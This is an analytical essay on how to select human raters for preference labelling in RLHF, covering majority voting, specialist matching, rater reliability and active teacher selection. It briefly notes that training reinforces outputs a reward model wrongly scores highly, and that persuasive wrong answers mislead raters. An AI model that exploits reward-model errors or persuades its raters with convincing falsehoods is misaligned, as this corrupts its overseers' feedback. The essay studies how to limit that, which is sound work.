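Suppose each rater has a 65% chance of picking the better answer, and each decides independently. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 ≈ 0.72

The same calculation gives 76% for five raters and 94% for 25. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, and it is the best reason to think that many ordinary judgments can replace a single excellent one. Three raters at $28 an hour cost slightly less than one at $90, so on these numbers the expensive rater is worth hiring only if they are right more than 72% of the time.

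Stiennon and colleagues measured the effect with real raters. Two raters agreed with each other 72% of the time, and a single rater agreed with a researcher about equally often. The most common verdict among three raters matched the researcher's 77% of the time. If everyone, including the researchers, were right 83% of the time, made independent mistakes and found every pair equally hard, the expected figure would be 78%. So the raters' errors canceled nearly as well as independent errors would. But the study measured agreement with researchers, so any mistake that researchers and raters both tended to make counted as a correct label.

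Condorcet's jury theorem supports adding raters only if each rater is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose one answer contains a convincing error, and each rater has a 45% chance of choosing correctly. A majority of three is right 43% of the time, a majority of five 41%, and a majority of 25 only 31%. Adding raters makes the label less accurate, even though the larger number of votes makes it look more reliable. This may happen even when raters can't see each other's votes, because they all read the same persuasive answer and lack the same piece of knowledge.

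Average accuracy can hide pairs on which majority voting makes the labels worse. Suppose raters are right 70% of the time on four fifths of the pairs and 45% of the time on the misleading fifth, for an average of 65%. A majority of five is then right 75% of the time overall, almost the same as if every pair had been equally easy. A developer checking the labels against known answers would see a ten-point gain, even though accuracy on the misleading fifth had fallen. That fifth is likely to grow, because training reinforces outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly. In Wen and colleagues' experiment on persuasive wrong answers, raters' average accuracy fell below 50% on one version of the reading task.

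Common ways of cleaning up labels can make them less accurate. For NVIDIA's dataset, Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgments of each pair, kept the three that were closest to one another, and threw out the pair if even those three were far apart. This removes careless ratings, but if four people accept a false claim and the fifth looks it up, it also discards the fifth person's better-informed judgment as an outlier.

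For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), sixteen people compared long research reports. At least three people judged each pair, ties were not allowed, and the majority decided. The researchers relied on the vote to handle ambiguity, but it would not correct for a false claim deep in a long report if most raters missed it.

A reward model can prefer a confident wrong answer even when its training averages over thousands of labels. Researchers at Anthropic tested theirs on two answers they had written to a question about how US presidential elections work. One was an admission of ignorance, and the other was a confident explanation that gave the total number of electors as 270 instead of 538. The reward model strongly preferred the confident one, perhaps partly because such hand-written text was unlike anything in its training data.

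### Improving the raters already hired

Before replacing generalists who have begun to miss errors, a developer can train them, rewrite their instructions, give them more time or let them look things up. Developers do all of these but have seldom measured the effect of any one.

Training has the most evidence behind it. Ziegler's team had sent Scale AI written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters paid practice, with immediate feedback on some comparisons explaining what the researchers had chosen and why. Later, 10 to 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared set, so the team could find and discuss disagreements. Raters also wrote down their interpretation of a summary before seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. The team also dismissed its weakest raters, which is another reason not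 to credit training alone for the better agreement with researchers.

Other projects report what training they gave but not what it achieved. *MENLO* (2025), a study of how natural model answers sound in 47 languages, describes live sessions, practice tests with an 80% pass mark, and retraining for those who failed. The practice tests for its expert raters used English examples, so passing showed that a rater understood the guidelines but was much weaker evidence of how well they would judge answers in another language.

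Discussion may catch convincing errors better than voting does. Stiennon's researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% after discussing a comparison. Some of that increase surely comes from people giving way to each other. But a rater who has spotted a false claim can explain it to the others instead of being outvoted. Asking for written reasons is a cheaper way to let raters explain what they noticed. NVIDIA's raters had to justify each choice in a sentence or two, and a developer could read the dissenters' reasons before discarding their labels.

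The same money can buy more votes or more time per judgment. At $28 an hour, five three-minute judgments cost $7, as does one fifteen-minute judgment. On ordinary pairs, the slower rater's accuracy would have to rise from 65% to 76% to match the majority vote of five. On misleading pairs, any improvement on 45% would beat the vote's 41%. This favours many quick judgments early in training and fewer, slower ones once persuasive errors become common, provided the extra time improves accuracy.

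A rater with a search engine can check a date or a broken link, but may not know which step of a tax calculation to doubt. Wang and colleagues encouraged their raters to search the internet and banned them from using language models. All the raters worked under the same rule, so we can't tell from the dataset how much searching helped. Before replacing any raters, a developer could sensibly test this by giving half the pool extra time or search tools on a set of pairs with known answers.

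### What developers have done since 2025

The most public move away from generalist raters came in September 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed about 500 of the generalist "AI tutors" who helped train its Grok chatbot. They made up a third of its annotation team, according to The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025). xAI told them it no longer needed most generalist positions and called the change a "strategic pivot". It also promised to make its specialist team ten times larger, with people from fields such as medicine and finance, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. This staffing decision is only weak evidence that the generalists' labels had become worse.

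The new policy also ran into problems. xAI paused hiring of specialists in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026), which added that rivals typically rely on large numbers of contractors from outside firms. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reported that hundreds of experts remained on the team.

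NVIDIA kept its general raters for 46% of the comparisons in its dataset and hired specialists for the rest. It required a relevant degree for scientific questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for comparisons in other languages.

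## The case for matching specialists to the answers

A generalist can say which of two birthday poems is nicer, but may not notice that one of two answers about blood thinners recommends a dangerous dose. On the specialist view, a doctor or pharmacist should compare those two answers, and as training moves the policy from everyday requests into medicine, law or programming, the developer should change raters to match. The argument assumes that some faults are visible only to people who know the subject, so extra votes from people who don't know it cannot reveal them. It doesn't assume that specialists are more careful.

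### The expertise problem

Daniels-Koch and Freedman gave this argument a mathematical form. In the usual choice formula, each rater has a single reliability β. They made β a function of the pair, so that the same person can be reliable on one pair and close to guessing on another:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(A, B) × Δ))

Each rater's β peaks at 1 in the centre of a home region and falls off around it in a bell curve. When two answers differ in quality by 2, a rater picks the better one 88% of the time at the centre and 55% of the time where β has dropped to 0.1. A training program does not have these values, so it has to work out which rater to trust on which pair, and which pairs to ask about. Daniels-Koch and Freedman call this the *expertise problem*.

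Because β depends on both answers together, no one is qualified to compare some pairs, even when each answer falls within someone's field. Suppose a user asks what to do about a back injury at work, and one answer covers treatment while the other covers a compensation claim. A doctor can assess the first and a lawyer the second, but neither is well placed to say which is better.

In their experiment, four simulated raters, each with a different home region, compared clips from two standard control tasks that involve no language. In cartpole, a program balances a pole on a moving cart, and in walker, it makes a two-legged figure walk. PEBBLE, an existing preference-learning program, learned from the raters' choices. The table gives the average final reward and standard deviation over five runs. The maximum reward is 1,000.

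| Who judged, and which pairs | Cartpole | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Random rater, pairs the reward models disagreed about | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most reliable rater, same kind of pairs | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most reliable rater, pairs of similar clips | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most reliable rater, a mixture of both criteria | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

On walker, choosing the most reliable rater made a difference far too large to be luck. The cartpole result is less certain because there were only five runs, with spreads above 300, and the gain of 360 points is about 1.7 times its standard error.

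The more important limitation is that the researchers gave the program every rater's β for every pair. They say themselves that this won't be possible with real people, whose expertise is not directly visible to an algorithm. So the experiment estimates what perfect matching might be worth, in a simple setting, and leaves open how much of that a developer could get. (Even a developer who knew every β might not want the most reliable rater each time, since that person's label is not always the one that teaches the reward model most.)

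The simulation may understate the case for specialists because its raters can't do worse than guessing (β never falls below zero). Real raters did worse than guessing on one version of Wen and colleagues' reading task. When that happens, replacing a generalist with someone who recognizes the error improves the label by more than the simulation allows.

Developers might try to estimate annotators' reliability from the labels themselves. *REALM* (2026) describes a method that learns one score between 0 and 1 for each annotator during training, without known answers. The method ranked the annotators correctly in all fifteen tests. But on PIQA, a benchmark with two options per question, as in preference comparisons, it gave a score of 0.28 to an annotator whose true score was 0.9. A single score per person also can't show that someone is good at chemistry but poor at contract law.

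*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) and *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) also estimate raters' reliability while learning their preferences. Without known answers, such methods have to rely heavily on agreement among raters, so they can penalize a well-informed dissenter, as NVIDIA's filtering of outliers could.

### Matching in practice

Projects that use specialists have mostly chosen them by degrees, work experience and entrance tests. *Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in unusual detail. The team, mainly at the Russian bank Sber, built POLLUX, a benchmark for which specialists scored seven language models' answers in Russian. The scores were used to evaluate finished models rather than to train one, but a developer matching raters to answers during training would need to take much the same steps.

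The researchers first used software to sort 181,000 prompts from real chatbot users into 4,500 clusters. Three of the researchers gave each cluster a short task name, such as "story title generation", and merging similar names left 35 types of task. Ten panels of specialists, in fields such as law, journalism, translation and programming, then divided these into 152 narrower tasks.

Candidates for the panels needed a relevant education, practical experience and some familiarity with language models. Supervisors trained them on examples of good, bad and hard-to-score answers. Candidates then took an exam, in which supervisors compared their scores with reference scores and required a match of 0.7. When the scores differed, a supervisor read the candidate's written reasons to see how serious the discrepancy was. This is sensible because a candidate who disagrees with the reference may have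 noticed something its writer missed.

The team assigned work by criterion instead of giving each answer to one panel. Ordinary raters checked for repetition and garbled text, editors checked spelling and grammar, and the panel for the field judged matters such as terminology and factual accuracy. For example, one reviewer thought a model-written appeal ruling matched the style of a court ruling, but pointed out that it ignored the separate procedure and rules for sports disputes, an omission that a generalist would probably have missed.

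When more than one panel could claim a task, it went to the panel that matched the style of the prompt, so a request written as legal business went to the law panel. This rule is easy to apply, but it does not help with an answer that mixes law and medicine. A developer could send such an answer to both panels and ask each to judge the part in its field, at roughly twice the cost.

Training adds difficulties that a benchmark can avoid. Martynov and colleagues dropped 43.5% of their clusters because no other cluster shared the same task name, but a chatbot's users will keep sending unusual requests, and somebody has to judge the answers. The exam would also need updating as the policy's answers change, like the questions Scale AI used to screen raters for Ziegler and colleagues.

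Occasional classification errors need not do much damage. If specialists are right 90% of the time in their own field and 60% outside it, and the classifier sends nine pairs in ten to the right field, the labels are right 87% of the time. Consistent errors are worse, because they can leave a whole type of mistake unlabeled. For example, a request to make a letter to a landlord more polite looks like an editing task, even if one of the two rewrites waives a legal right. A system that classifies only the prompt will send every such pair to generalists, and the reward model will learn nothing about the legal mistake. Classifying the answers as well would catch some of these cases and help the developer notice when the policy starts introducing new subjects in its answers to familiar kinds of request.

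### Specialists and generalists on the same answers

The case for paying specialists depends on their labels being both different from generalists' labels and better. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) uses MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons, to examine whether the labels differ. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses the same data, describes the experts as having graduate degrees in the relevant field.

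On 2,885 pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The crowdworkers and experts still reached different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs. Usually one group called a tie, but on 9.2% of the pairs they chose opposite winners. Across the whole dataset, they chose opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of pairs, depending on the rule for settling split votes.

Chance could account for a good part of this disagreement. If the two groups were equally good and every rater picked the better answer 82% of the time, with no ties, two crowdworkers and two experts would disagree on about 9% of the pairs on which each group was unanimous. Comparing two crowdworkers with two others would show how much disagreement to expect without a difference in expertise, but MultiPref has only two crowdworkers per pair. Some evidence counts against this explanation. If the disagreement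 came mostly from near-ties, it should be rarer when one model is much better than the other. But under a rule that also counts split votes, it was about as common for the most unequal models (51.4%) as for the most closely matched (48.1%). This evidence is weaker than it seems because a better model doesn't give a better answer every time.

Jha's figures also can't show which group was right, and the experts disagreed with each other on half of all the pairs.

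Creative writing offers a sharper contrast and a rare look at what happens as the model changes. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, asked 28 writers, nearly all from graduate creative writing programs, to imitate passages by well-known authors, and had language models do the same. The writers and 131 college-educated lay judges then judged pairs of human and AI passages without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. The majority vote of three writers or five lay judges decided each pair.

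| How the AI passages were produced | Writers preferred the human passage | Lay judges preferred the human passage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting, 150 pairs | 82.7% | 44.0% |
| After further training on the author's complete works, 90 pairs | 37.8% | 31.1% |

Before the further training, lay judges and writers would have given a developer nearly opposite advice. The lay judges tended to reward passages that flowed and were easy to follow. One complained about the long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for them. The writers objected to over-explanation and stock phrases. After the training, the gap between the groups shrank from 38.7 points to 6.7, possibly because the training had removed the clichés and awkward phrasing that only the writers had marked down.

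Lay judges agreed with one another only slightly more than chance, so their 44% might have been mostly noise, but a related experiment makes that less likely. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 516 general readers favored the AI passages for quality under ordinary prompting (an odds ratio of 1.82, where 1 means no preference), while 28 readers with creative writing training strongly favored the human ones (0.13). The general readers had a real preference, and a reward model trained on their labels would probably have encouraged the faults that the trained readers disliked.

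These results suggest that a better model doesn't always need more expert raters. Specialists mattered most while the model had faults that only they objected to, and much less once those faults were gone. But the model lost those faults through training on books, not on preferences. Preference training on lay judgments might have left the faults in place, so specialists would still have been needed. Findings about taste in fiction are also a poor guide to medicine, where an answer can be wrong whatever its readers think.

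In medicine, the closest comparison asked physicians and laypeople different questions. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, collected 90 chatbot answers to health questions posted on Reddit. Five physicians scored the answers for accuracy, completeness, urgency and possible harm. Ten laypeople scored the same answers for clarity, trustworthiness and how easy they were to act on. The laypeople's ratings were favorable on all three measures and varied little. They were not asked to look for errors, so their ratings don't show that they missed any. Still, a reward model can learn very little from scores that barely vary, even about which answers laypeople trust.

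### Effects on the trained model

Better labels matter only if they lead to a better policy, and the evidence that they do is thin. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained reward models on different parts of their dataset and tested them on JudgeBench, which measures whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. On the coding questions, a reward model trained only on the software engineers' code labels scored 54.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. One trained only on the science labels scored 66.7%. Removing the code labels from the full dataset left the score unchanged at 71.4%.

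That test has only 42 coding questions, so a few answers move the score a lot. The researchers also offer a plausible explanation. Their instructions asked the raters to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, but the test counts only correctness. If that explains the result, the software engineers may have done what they were asked. A developer who chooses a specialist still has to decide what the specialist should reward, and can waste the specialist's knowledge by asking about the wrong thing.

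Wang and colleagues also trained a chatbot, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, using a reward model built from their general, science and code labels. Its score on the coding tasks in WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, rose from 51.7 to 62.0. Training with an older NVIDIA reward model instead raised it to 57.6. The use of specialists may explain some of the difference, but the new labels were also more numerous and covered newer and longer conversations.

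In *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafted criteria for judging answers and physicians corrected them, producing 7,034 verified examples. The team then drew general principles from these examples and used them to write criteria for questions that no physician had seen. A fairly small model trained this way scored 33.4% on HealthBench-Hard, a demanding test of health conversations, ahead of the much larger DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3. This is good evidence that training on specialists' judgments can work, but it doesn't show how much worse the model would have been if careful people without medical training had corrected the criteria.

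To answer that, a developer would have specialists and generalists label the same answers, train one policy on each set of labels, and compare the two policies on questions with known answers. None of these studies did this. MultiPref already contains both kinds of label, so the reward-model half of the experiment would need no new ones. Jha expects the choice of raters to affect reward models but did not train any, and the *ResponseRank* experiments used one randomly chosen label of the four for each pair, which mixes expert and crowdworker labels.

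### Cost and supply

Specialists' pay varies widely. Martynov and colleagues paid an average of $10.73 an hour in Russia. Scoring 11,500 answers took 24,447 hours and cost $262,316, or about $23 an answer. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images as well as text, the company Surge AI recruited experts in 30 subjects at $250 an hour. At that rate, the Russian project would have cost about $6 million.

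Nine generalists at $28 an hour cost about as much as one specialist at $250. If a single generalist is right on 65% of ordinary pairs and 45% of misleading ones, as assumed earlier, a majority of nine would be right on 83% and 38%. A specialist would have to beat 83% to be worth the money on ordinary pairs, but even a mediocre one would be well worth it on misleading pairs. This favors paying for specialists in subjects where persuasive errors are common and leaving most other pairs to generalists. But a developer usually can't tell in advance which pairs are misleading. The subject is only a rough guide, which is one reason to check a small sample of generalists' labels in every subject.

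Even with enough money, a developer may not find enough specialists. Martynov and colleagues usually had two specialists per judgment because they could not find more, and for technical problems they had only one. They also tested only three of the seven models on 800 of the prompts, because the specialists were available for only a short time. *SurveyLens* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written reviews of research, recruited 30 people across ten disciplines who had a PhD or were finishing one, but only one each in biology, physics and psychology. When a field has only one specialist, nobody can tell that person's quirks from the field's standards, and if they leave, the developer has no specialist in that field. A biologist who studies birds may also know little about the protein chemistry in the next pair of answers.

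A large business has grown up around this demand. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups paying white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. It reports that Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, which is at least $133 each on average. The total covers all of Mercor's contract work, so we can't tell from it how much went to preference comparisons or how quickly that part is growing. xAI paused hiring specialists in June, so not every developer kept expanding.

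Wang and colleagues argued in 2025 that specialists' labels must still be valuable, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI kept hiring specialists even though they had the strongest models. The hiring shows what those companies believed, but it is weaker evidence that the labels improved their models, since companies can also hire out of caution or because their rivals do.

### Answers beyond any one specialist

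Matching assumes that a suitable person exists, which becomes less certain as models improve. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerned how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. To choose honestly between two such proofs, someone would first have to check whether each was correct. A training run needs thousands of comparisons, and no developer could assemble nine mathematicians for each of them.

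When an answer is too broad for one person to judge, specialists can each judge part of it. This works best when the parts can be judged separately, and each specialist must be highly accurate. If ten specialists each judge their part correctly 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is about 60%. Someone also has to check that the parts fit together, and decide what to do when the answer with better medical advice has worse legal advice.

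Another option is to avoid asking questions that nobody can answer well. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried this by choosing pairs of similar clips, which were more likely to fall within one rater's region. Choosing by similarity alone seemed to hurt performance on cartpole, perhaps because the program learns little from comparing two nearly identical clips. Choosing similar pairs on which the reward models disagreed gave the best average there, 794, compared with 756 without the similarity rule, but that difference is well within the spread between runs.

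A developer could apply the same idea to language models by generating two answers to the workplace injury question that both focus on treatment, and sending them to a doctor. The doctor's label would be more reliable, but it would not train the reward model to recognize when treatment advice is more useful than legal advice. And if the policy begins to produce answers that no available specialist understands, the reward model will still score those answers even if the developer leaves them out of the comparisons.

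## The case for asking the most informative rater

A third view is that a developer with a limited labeling budget should seek the labels that give the reward model the most information, even though these sometimes come from a rater who makes mistakes. The generalist and specialist views both treat a wrong label as wasted money.

Active learning usually means choosing which example to have labelled, but researchers also chose the labeller before anyone trained chatbots on preferences. In *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing*, Chen, Jiao and Lin (2016) picked both the next pair of items and the crowdworker to compare them, under a fixed budget. Their method ranked the items accurately at a lower labelling cost, on synthetic and real data. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) extends the choice to language models, so the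 developer decides which person or model to ask.

### What mistakes reveal

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) give the basic argument in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*. If answer A is slightly better than answer B, a rater who never errs picks A every time, so a hundred of that rater's labels show that A is better but not by how much. A less reliable rater usually picks A but sometimes B. In the choice formula, people make more mistakes when two answers are close, so the share of votes for B shows how close they are.

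A reward model must estimate how much better one answer is than another, as well as which is better. Training trades off a higher score against the penalty for moving the policy away from its starting point, and a likely small improvement against an unlikely large one. The order of the answers alone isn't enough to make either tradeoff.

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) gives a good example of this. A program recommends conferences to a PhD student who values application papers at 8 points, benchmark papers at 5 and theory papers at 1. One conference offers 80% applications and 20% theory, for an average of 6.6. Another offers 20% applications and 80% benchmarks, for an average of 5.6. If the student valued applications at 6 instead of 8, the order of the three kinds of paper would be the same, but the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2,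 and the program should recommend the second conference.

### How much one label teaches

In the choice formula, a rater picks the better answer with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)). A small increase in the gap Δ raises p by βp(1 − p) times that increase. A single label is a noisy reading of p, with variance p(1 − p). Squaring the slope and dividing by the variance gives what statisticians call the Fisher information, here the information that one label carries about the gap:

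I = β² × p(1 − p)

After n labels on the same pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1/√(nI), where I is the information per label. A rater who gives four times as much information per label can therefore reach the same precision with a quarter as many labels.

Raising β makes the rater's choices respond more sharply to the gap, which increases the information through the factor β². But it also moves p closer to 1, where labels are more predictable and so less informative, and this shrinks the factor p(1 − p). With x = βΔ, the information is x²p(1 − p)/Δ². For a given gap, it is largest when x(2p − 1) = 2, which gives x ≈ 2.4 and p ≈ 0.92. The rater whose label is most informative about the size of a gap is therefore one who gets that comparison right about 92% of the time.

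In an invented example, a generalist has β = 1.2 and a specialist has β = 5.

| | Generalist (β = 1.2) | Specialist (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of 2: chance of picking the better answer | 92% | 99.995% |
| Gap of 2: information in one label | 0.110 | 0.0011 |
| Gap of 0.2: chance of picking the better answer | 56% | 73% |
| Gap of 0.2: information in one label | 0.35 | 4.9 |

At a gap of 2, a label from the generalist carries nearly a hundred times as much information about the gap as one from the specialist. A hundred labels from the generalist would give an estimate of the gap with a standard error of about 0.3, while a hundred from the specialist would almost certainly be unanimous and show only that the gap is large. At a gap of 0.2, the generalist is close to guessing, and a label from the specialist carries about fourteen times as much information. The two are equally informative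 at a gap of about 0.9.

As a policy's answers converge, the better choice can switch from the generalist to the specialist even if neither person changes. Pay affects when to switch. If the specialist costs $250 an hour, the generalist costs $28 and they work at the same speed, the specialist becomes the better buy only when the gap falls below about 0.36.

### Size or direction?

The calculation measures how much information a label provides about the size of the gap. If the developer only wants to know which answer is better, the specialist is the better rater at both gaps, and the only reason to ask the generalist is price.

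Barnett and colleagues worked out when each of these matters. They modelled the learning program's estimate of a gap as a bell curve. If the curve is centred on zero, so that either answer might be better, or if it is very wide, the most informative rater has a high β. A lower β is best when the curve is narrow and lies mostly to one side of zero. It is then fairly certain which answer is better, and the main unknown is by how much.

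Barnett and colleagues tested the idea on simulated restaurant reviews. The program had to learn how much cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options mattered, and it could ask any of 21 simulated raters, whose β values ran evenly from 0 to 4. Each run had 100 randomly chosen pairs of restaurants, and they repeated the procedure 100 times. For every pair, the program calculated which rater's answer should improve its estimates most, and asked that rater. They found that this clearly beat always asking the most reliable rater, asking at random, or always asking a rater with β = 1. The most informative β fell over the course of a run, as the program worked out which features mattered and moved on to estimating how much they mattered.

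This result probably depends on the size of the gaps. In the simulation, two random restaurants typically differed by tens of points. At a gap of 20, even a rater with β = 0.2 is right 98% of the time, so almost every rater was well past the 92% peak, beyond which a less reliable rater is more informative. Gaps tend to be smaller in language-model training, and Meta's raters for Llama 2 reported more and more near-ties as the chatbot improved. The restaurant gaps also stayed the same size while the program grew more certain, but a policy in training keeps producing new kinds of answer, which can make the reward model uncertain again. Smaller gaps and renewed uncertainty both favour more reliable raters, so the drift toward less reliable ones may not carry over to chatbots.

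A developer can also measure a large gap without needing raters to misjudge it. Suppose three intermediate answers divide a gap of 2 into four steps of 0.5. The specialist gets about 8% of these smaller comparisons wrong. Adding up the four estimated steps gives 0.11 units of information about the whole gap per label, the same as asking the generalist to compare the two ends directly. A reward model does something similar whenever it learns from many overlapping pairs. The developer can also ask the specialist how much better one answer is, as Meta did with its four-point scale, but this only works if raters use the scale consistently.

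### When mistakes mislead

We can infer the size of the gap between two outputs from raters' mistakes only if those mistakes become more common as the gap shrinks, and not all mistakes do. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper, distinguishes a noisy rater, who errs mainly on close comparisons, from a mistaken one, whose labels flip at the same rate on easy and hard comparisons. No set of scores can explain the mistaken rater's labels.

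If raters choose at random one time in ten, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the specialist in the example would be right 95% of the time at a gap of 2. A developer who knew that β was 5 but ignored the random choices would infer from that 95% a gap of about 0.6. Modelling the random choices correctly removes this bias, but the information in the generalist's label still falls from 0.110 to 0.062, because some of the mistakes now have nothing to do with the gap.

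*Human irrationality* (2021) proves that choices following the formula can be arbitrarily more informative than perfectly rational ones. This benefit depends on modelling the irrationality correctly, which is hard when the raters are people.

The developer also has to know β. Labels depend only on the product of β and Δ, so an error in β causes an error in the estimated gap. If the developer believes the generalist's β is 5 when it is actually 1.2, a success rate of 92% leads to an estimated gap of 0.48 instead of the true gap of 2. The estimate still has the right direction but the wrong size, and the size was the reason for asking a less reliable rater.

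Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that assuming too high a β does more harm than assuming too low a one. They attribute this to the program becoming overconfident in each choice. At a gap of 2, a rater with β = 5 would make a mistake about once in 22,000 comparisons, so a program set to assume that β treats one mistake as overwhelming evidence against the true gap. Underestimating β makes the program draw weaker conclusions from each choice, and if the rater never errs, the true reward still fits the choices as well as any other.

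Ghosal and colleagues estimated β by giving people a known goal and measuring how closely their choices followed it. They used four goals and five responses to each. Fitting β this way improved learning in simulated grid worlds and in a study with people. This is harder for language models, because nobody knows the true score of an essay. A developer could ask raters to apply a precise written standard to answers whose scores under it are known, but a rater who applies someone else's standard well may be less reliable when applying their own.

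### Deciding when to ask

The calculations so far assume that the developer will ask somebody. Freedman and colleagues (2023, revised 2026) also let the program decide when to ask. They call the problem a *hidden utility bandit*, after the slot machines (one-armed bandits) in a standard problem about learning from trial and error.

At each step, the program either acts or asks. If it acts, it chooses one of several options, such as a conference to recommend. It then sees what kind of item comes up, such as a theory paper, but not its value to the user. If it asks, it pays a rater's fee and learns which of two items the rater prefers. All raters share the same underlying values, but each has a known β and a price. The program aims to collect as much value as possible over time, with early value counting for more.

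Their method, Active Teacher Selection, keeps a running estimate of how likely each set of values is. Before every step, it simulates many sequences of actions and questions, then takes the first step of the most promising one. Because it looks several steps ahead, it can ask a question despite the cost if the answer should improve later choices. Barnett's method considers only the benefit of the next label and ignores cost.

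Freedman and colleagues tested Active Teacher Selection on 20 versions of the conference task, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each. They compared it with programs that explored at random for 50, 100 or 200 steps, estimated the values once, and stopped asking. They designed these programs to resemble developers who collect a fixed batch of preferences and then train. Active Teacher Selection earned the most value and learned the values most accurately. It asked fewer questions than the others at first but kept asking occasionally to the end.

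They also tested a version that decided when to ask but got a random rater each time. It earned less and typically failed to identify the best conference. This is weaker support for choosing raters than it seems, because the three raters in the experiment were extreme. They were professors with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. The first chose at random. The second did barely better, picking the better of two kinds of paper about 51% of the time at a gap of 3. The third almost never made a mistake. The version with random raters therefore put two thirds of its questions to people who were more or less guessing.

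None of the professors was close to the 92% at which mistakes are most informative. As the paper points out, the second professor does teach more than the third about the size of a gap by the information formula, though still very little. A thousand of the second professor's labels would leave a standard error of about 6 points on a gap, when the scores in the example run from 1 to 8. The experiment is good evidence for avoiding raters who guess, but it provides very little evidence on whether to seek out imperfect ones. The programs that stopped asking were also at a disadvantage because they estimated the values from the second professor's answers.

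Cost had a clearer effect. When the researchers raised the professors' fees, the program asked less often, took longer to find the best conference and did slightly worse overall. They also applied the method to a simulated trial of COVID-19 vaccines, with medical tests in the role of raters. A symptom survey cost $1.20 and had a β of 0.36, an antigen test cost $42 and had a β of 1.32, and a laboratory PCR test cost $62 and had a β of 2.54. Active Teacher Selection identified the best vaccine using few tests. A program that vaccinated at every step and never tested anyone earned slightly more value during the trial, but it never found out which vaccine was best. A developer who judges a rating budget by this month's model could make the same mistake of giving up useful information for a small short-term gain.

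For now the method works only on small problems, because it has to track every possible combination of values. The conference task has three kinds of paper, while a language model's reward model has millions or billions of parameters. Freedman and colleagues suggest approximations for larger problems, and think their framework could also guide simpler rules of thumb.

### Choosing the comparison and the rater together

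Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developed a method that can handle the output of a language model, and revised the paper in 2026. They give each rater a separate β for each subject, which is a simple version of the expertise problem. The method then chooses the comparison and the rater at the same time:

1. A language model with its last layer removed turns each answer into a list of numbers, called features. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, so the method only has to learn the weights.
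2. The method estimates the weights from a small initial set of labels.
3. It considers every combination of an unlabelled comparison and a rater, and calculates how much that label should narrow the range of plausible weights.
4. It asks the rater in the best combination, adds the label to the data and estimates the weights again.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the labelling budget runs out.

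Step 3 follows a standard rule from the design of experiments, known as D-optimality. With many weights, the plausible values form a region in a space of many dimensions, and the rule picks the label that should shrink the region's volume most. The score for each combination works out as

β²p(1 − p) × u

where p comes from the current estimate of the weights, and u is larger for comparisons that test features the earlier labels left uncertain. The first part is the information formula from before. Since u doesn't depend on the rater, the choice of whom to ask about a given comparison comes down to β²p(1 − p), just as it did with the generalist and the specialist.

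Liu and colleagues prove that the most reliable rater is not always the most informative, and conclude that developers should not ask only lawyers and judges about legal questions. The proof doesn't fully support that conclusion, because in their model all raters agree about what makes a good answer and differ only in how closely they follow that standard. A non-lawyer's mistakes can be useful because they reveal how much better one answer is than another, but the model gives no reason to expect a non-lawyer to notice something a lawyer would miss.

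### What the experiments found

The researchers compared the full method with versions that chose only the comparison, only the rater, or neither. The first test was a pure simulation, with 20 raters, five subjects, five weights to learn and a budget of 1,000 labels. The program was given every β, and the choice formula generated the labels.

The second test used PRISM, a public dataset of scores that 1,500 people gave to chatbots' answers. The researchers sorted the people into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, and limited the labels to 5,000. To save computing time, the method chose labels in batches of 50 or 100. Each trained reward model then picked the best of two to four answers to a question, and the researchers looked up the score a person had given that answer. In the table, lower is better for the simulation and higher is better for PRISM.

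| What the method chose | Simulation: average error in the weights | PRISM: average score out of 100, batches of 50 | PRISM: average score out of 100, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison and rater | 1.25 | 69.74 | 69.78 |
| Comparison only | 1.48 | 68.45 | 68.43 |
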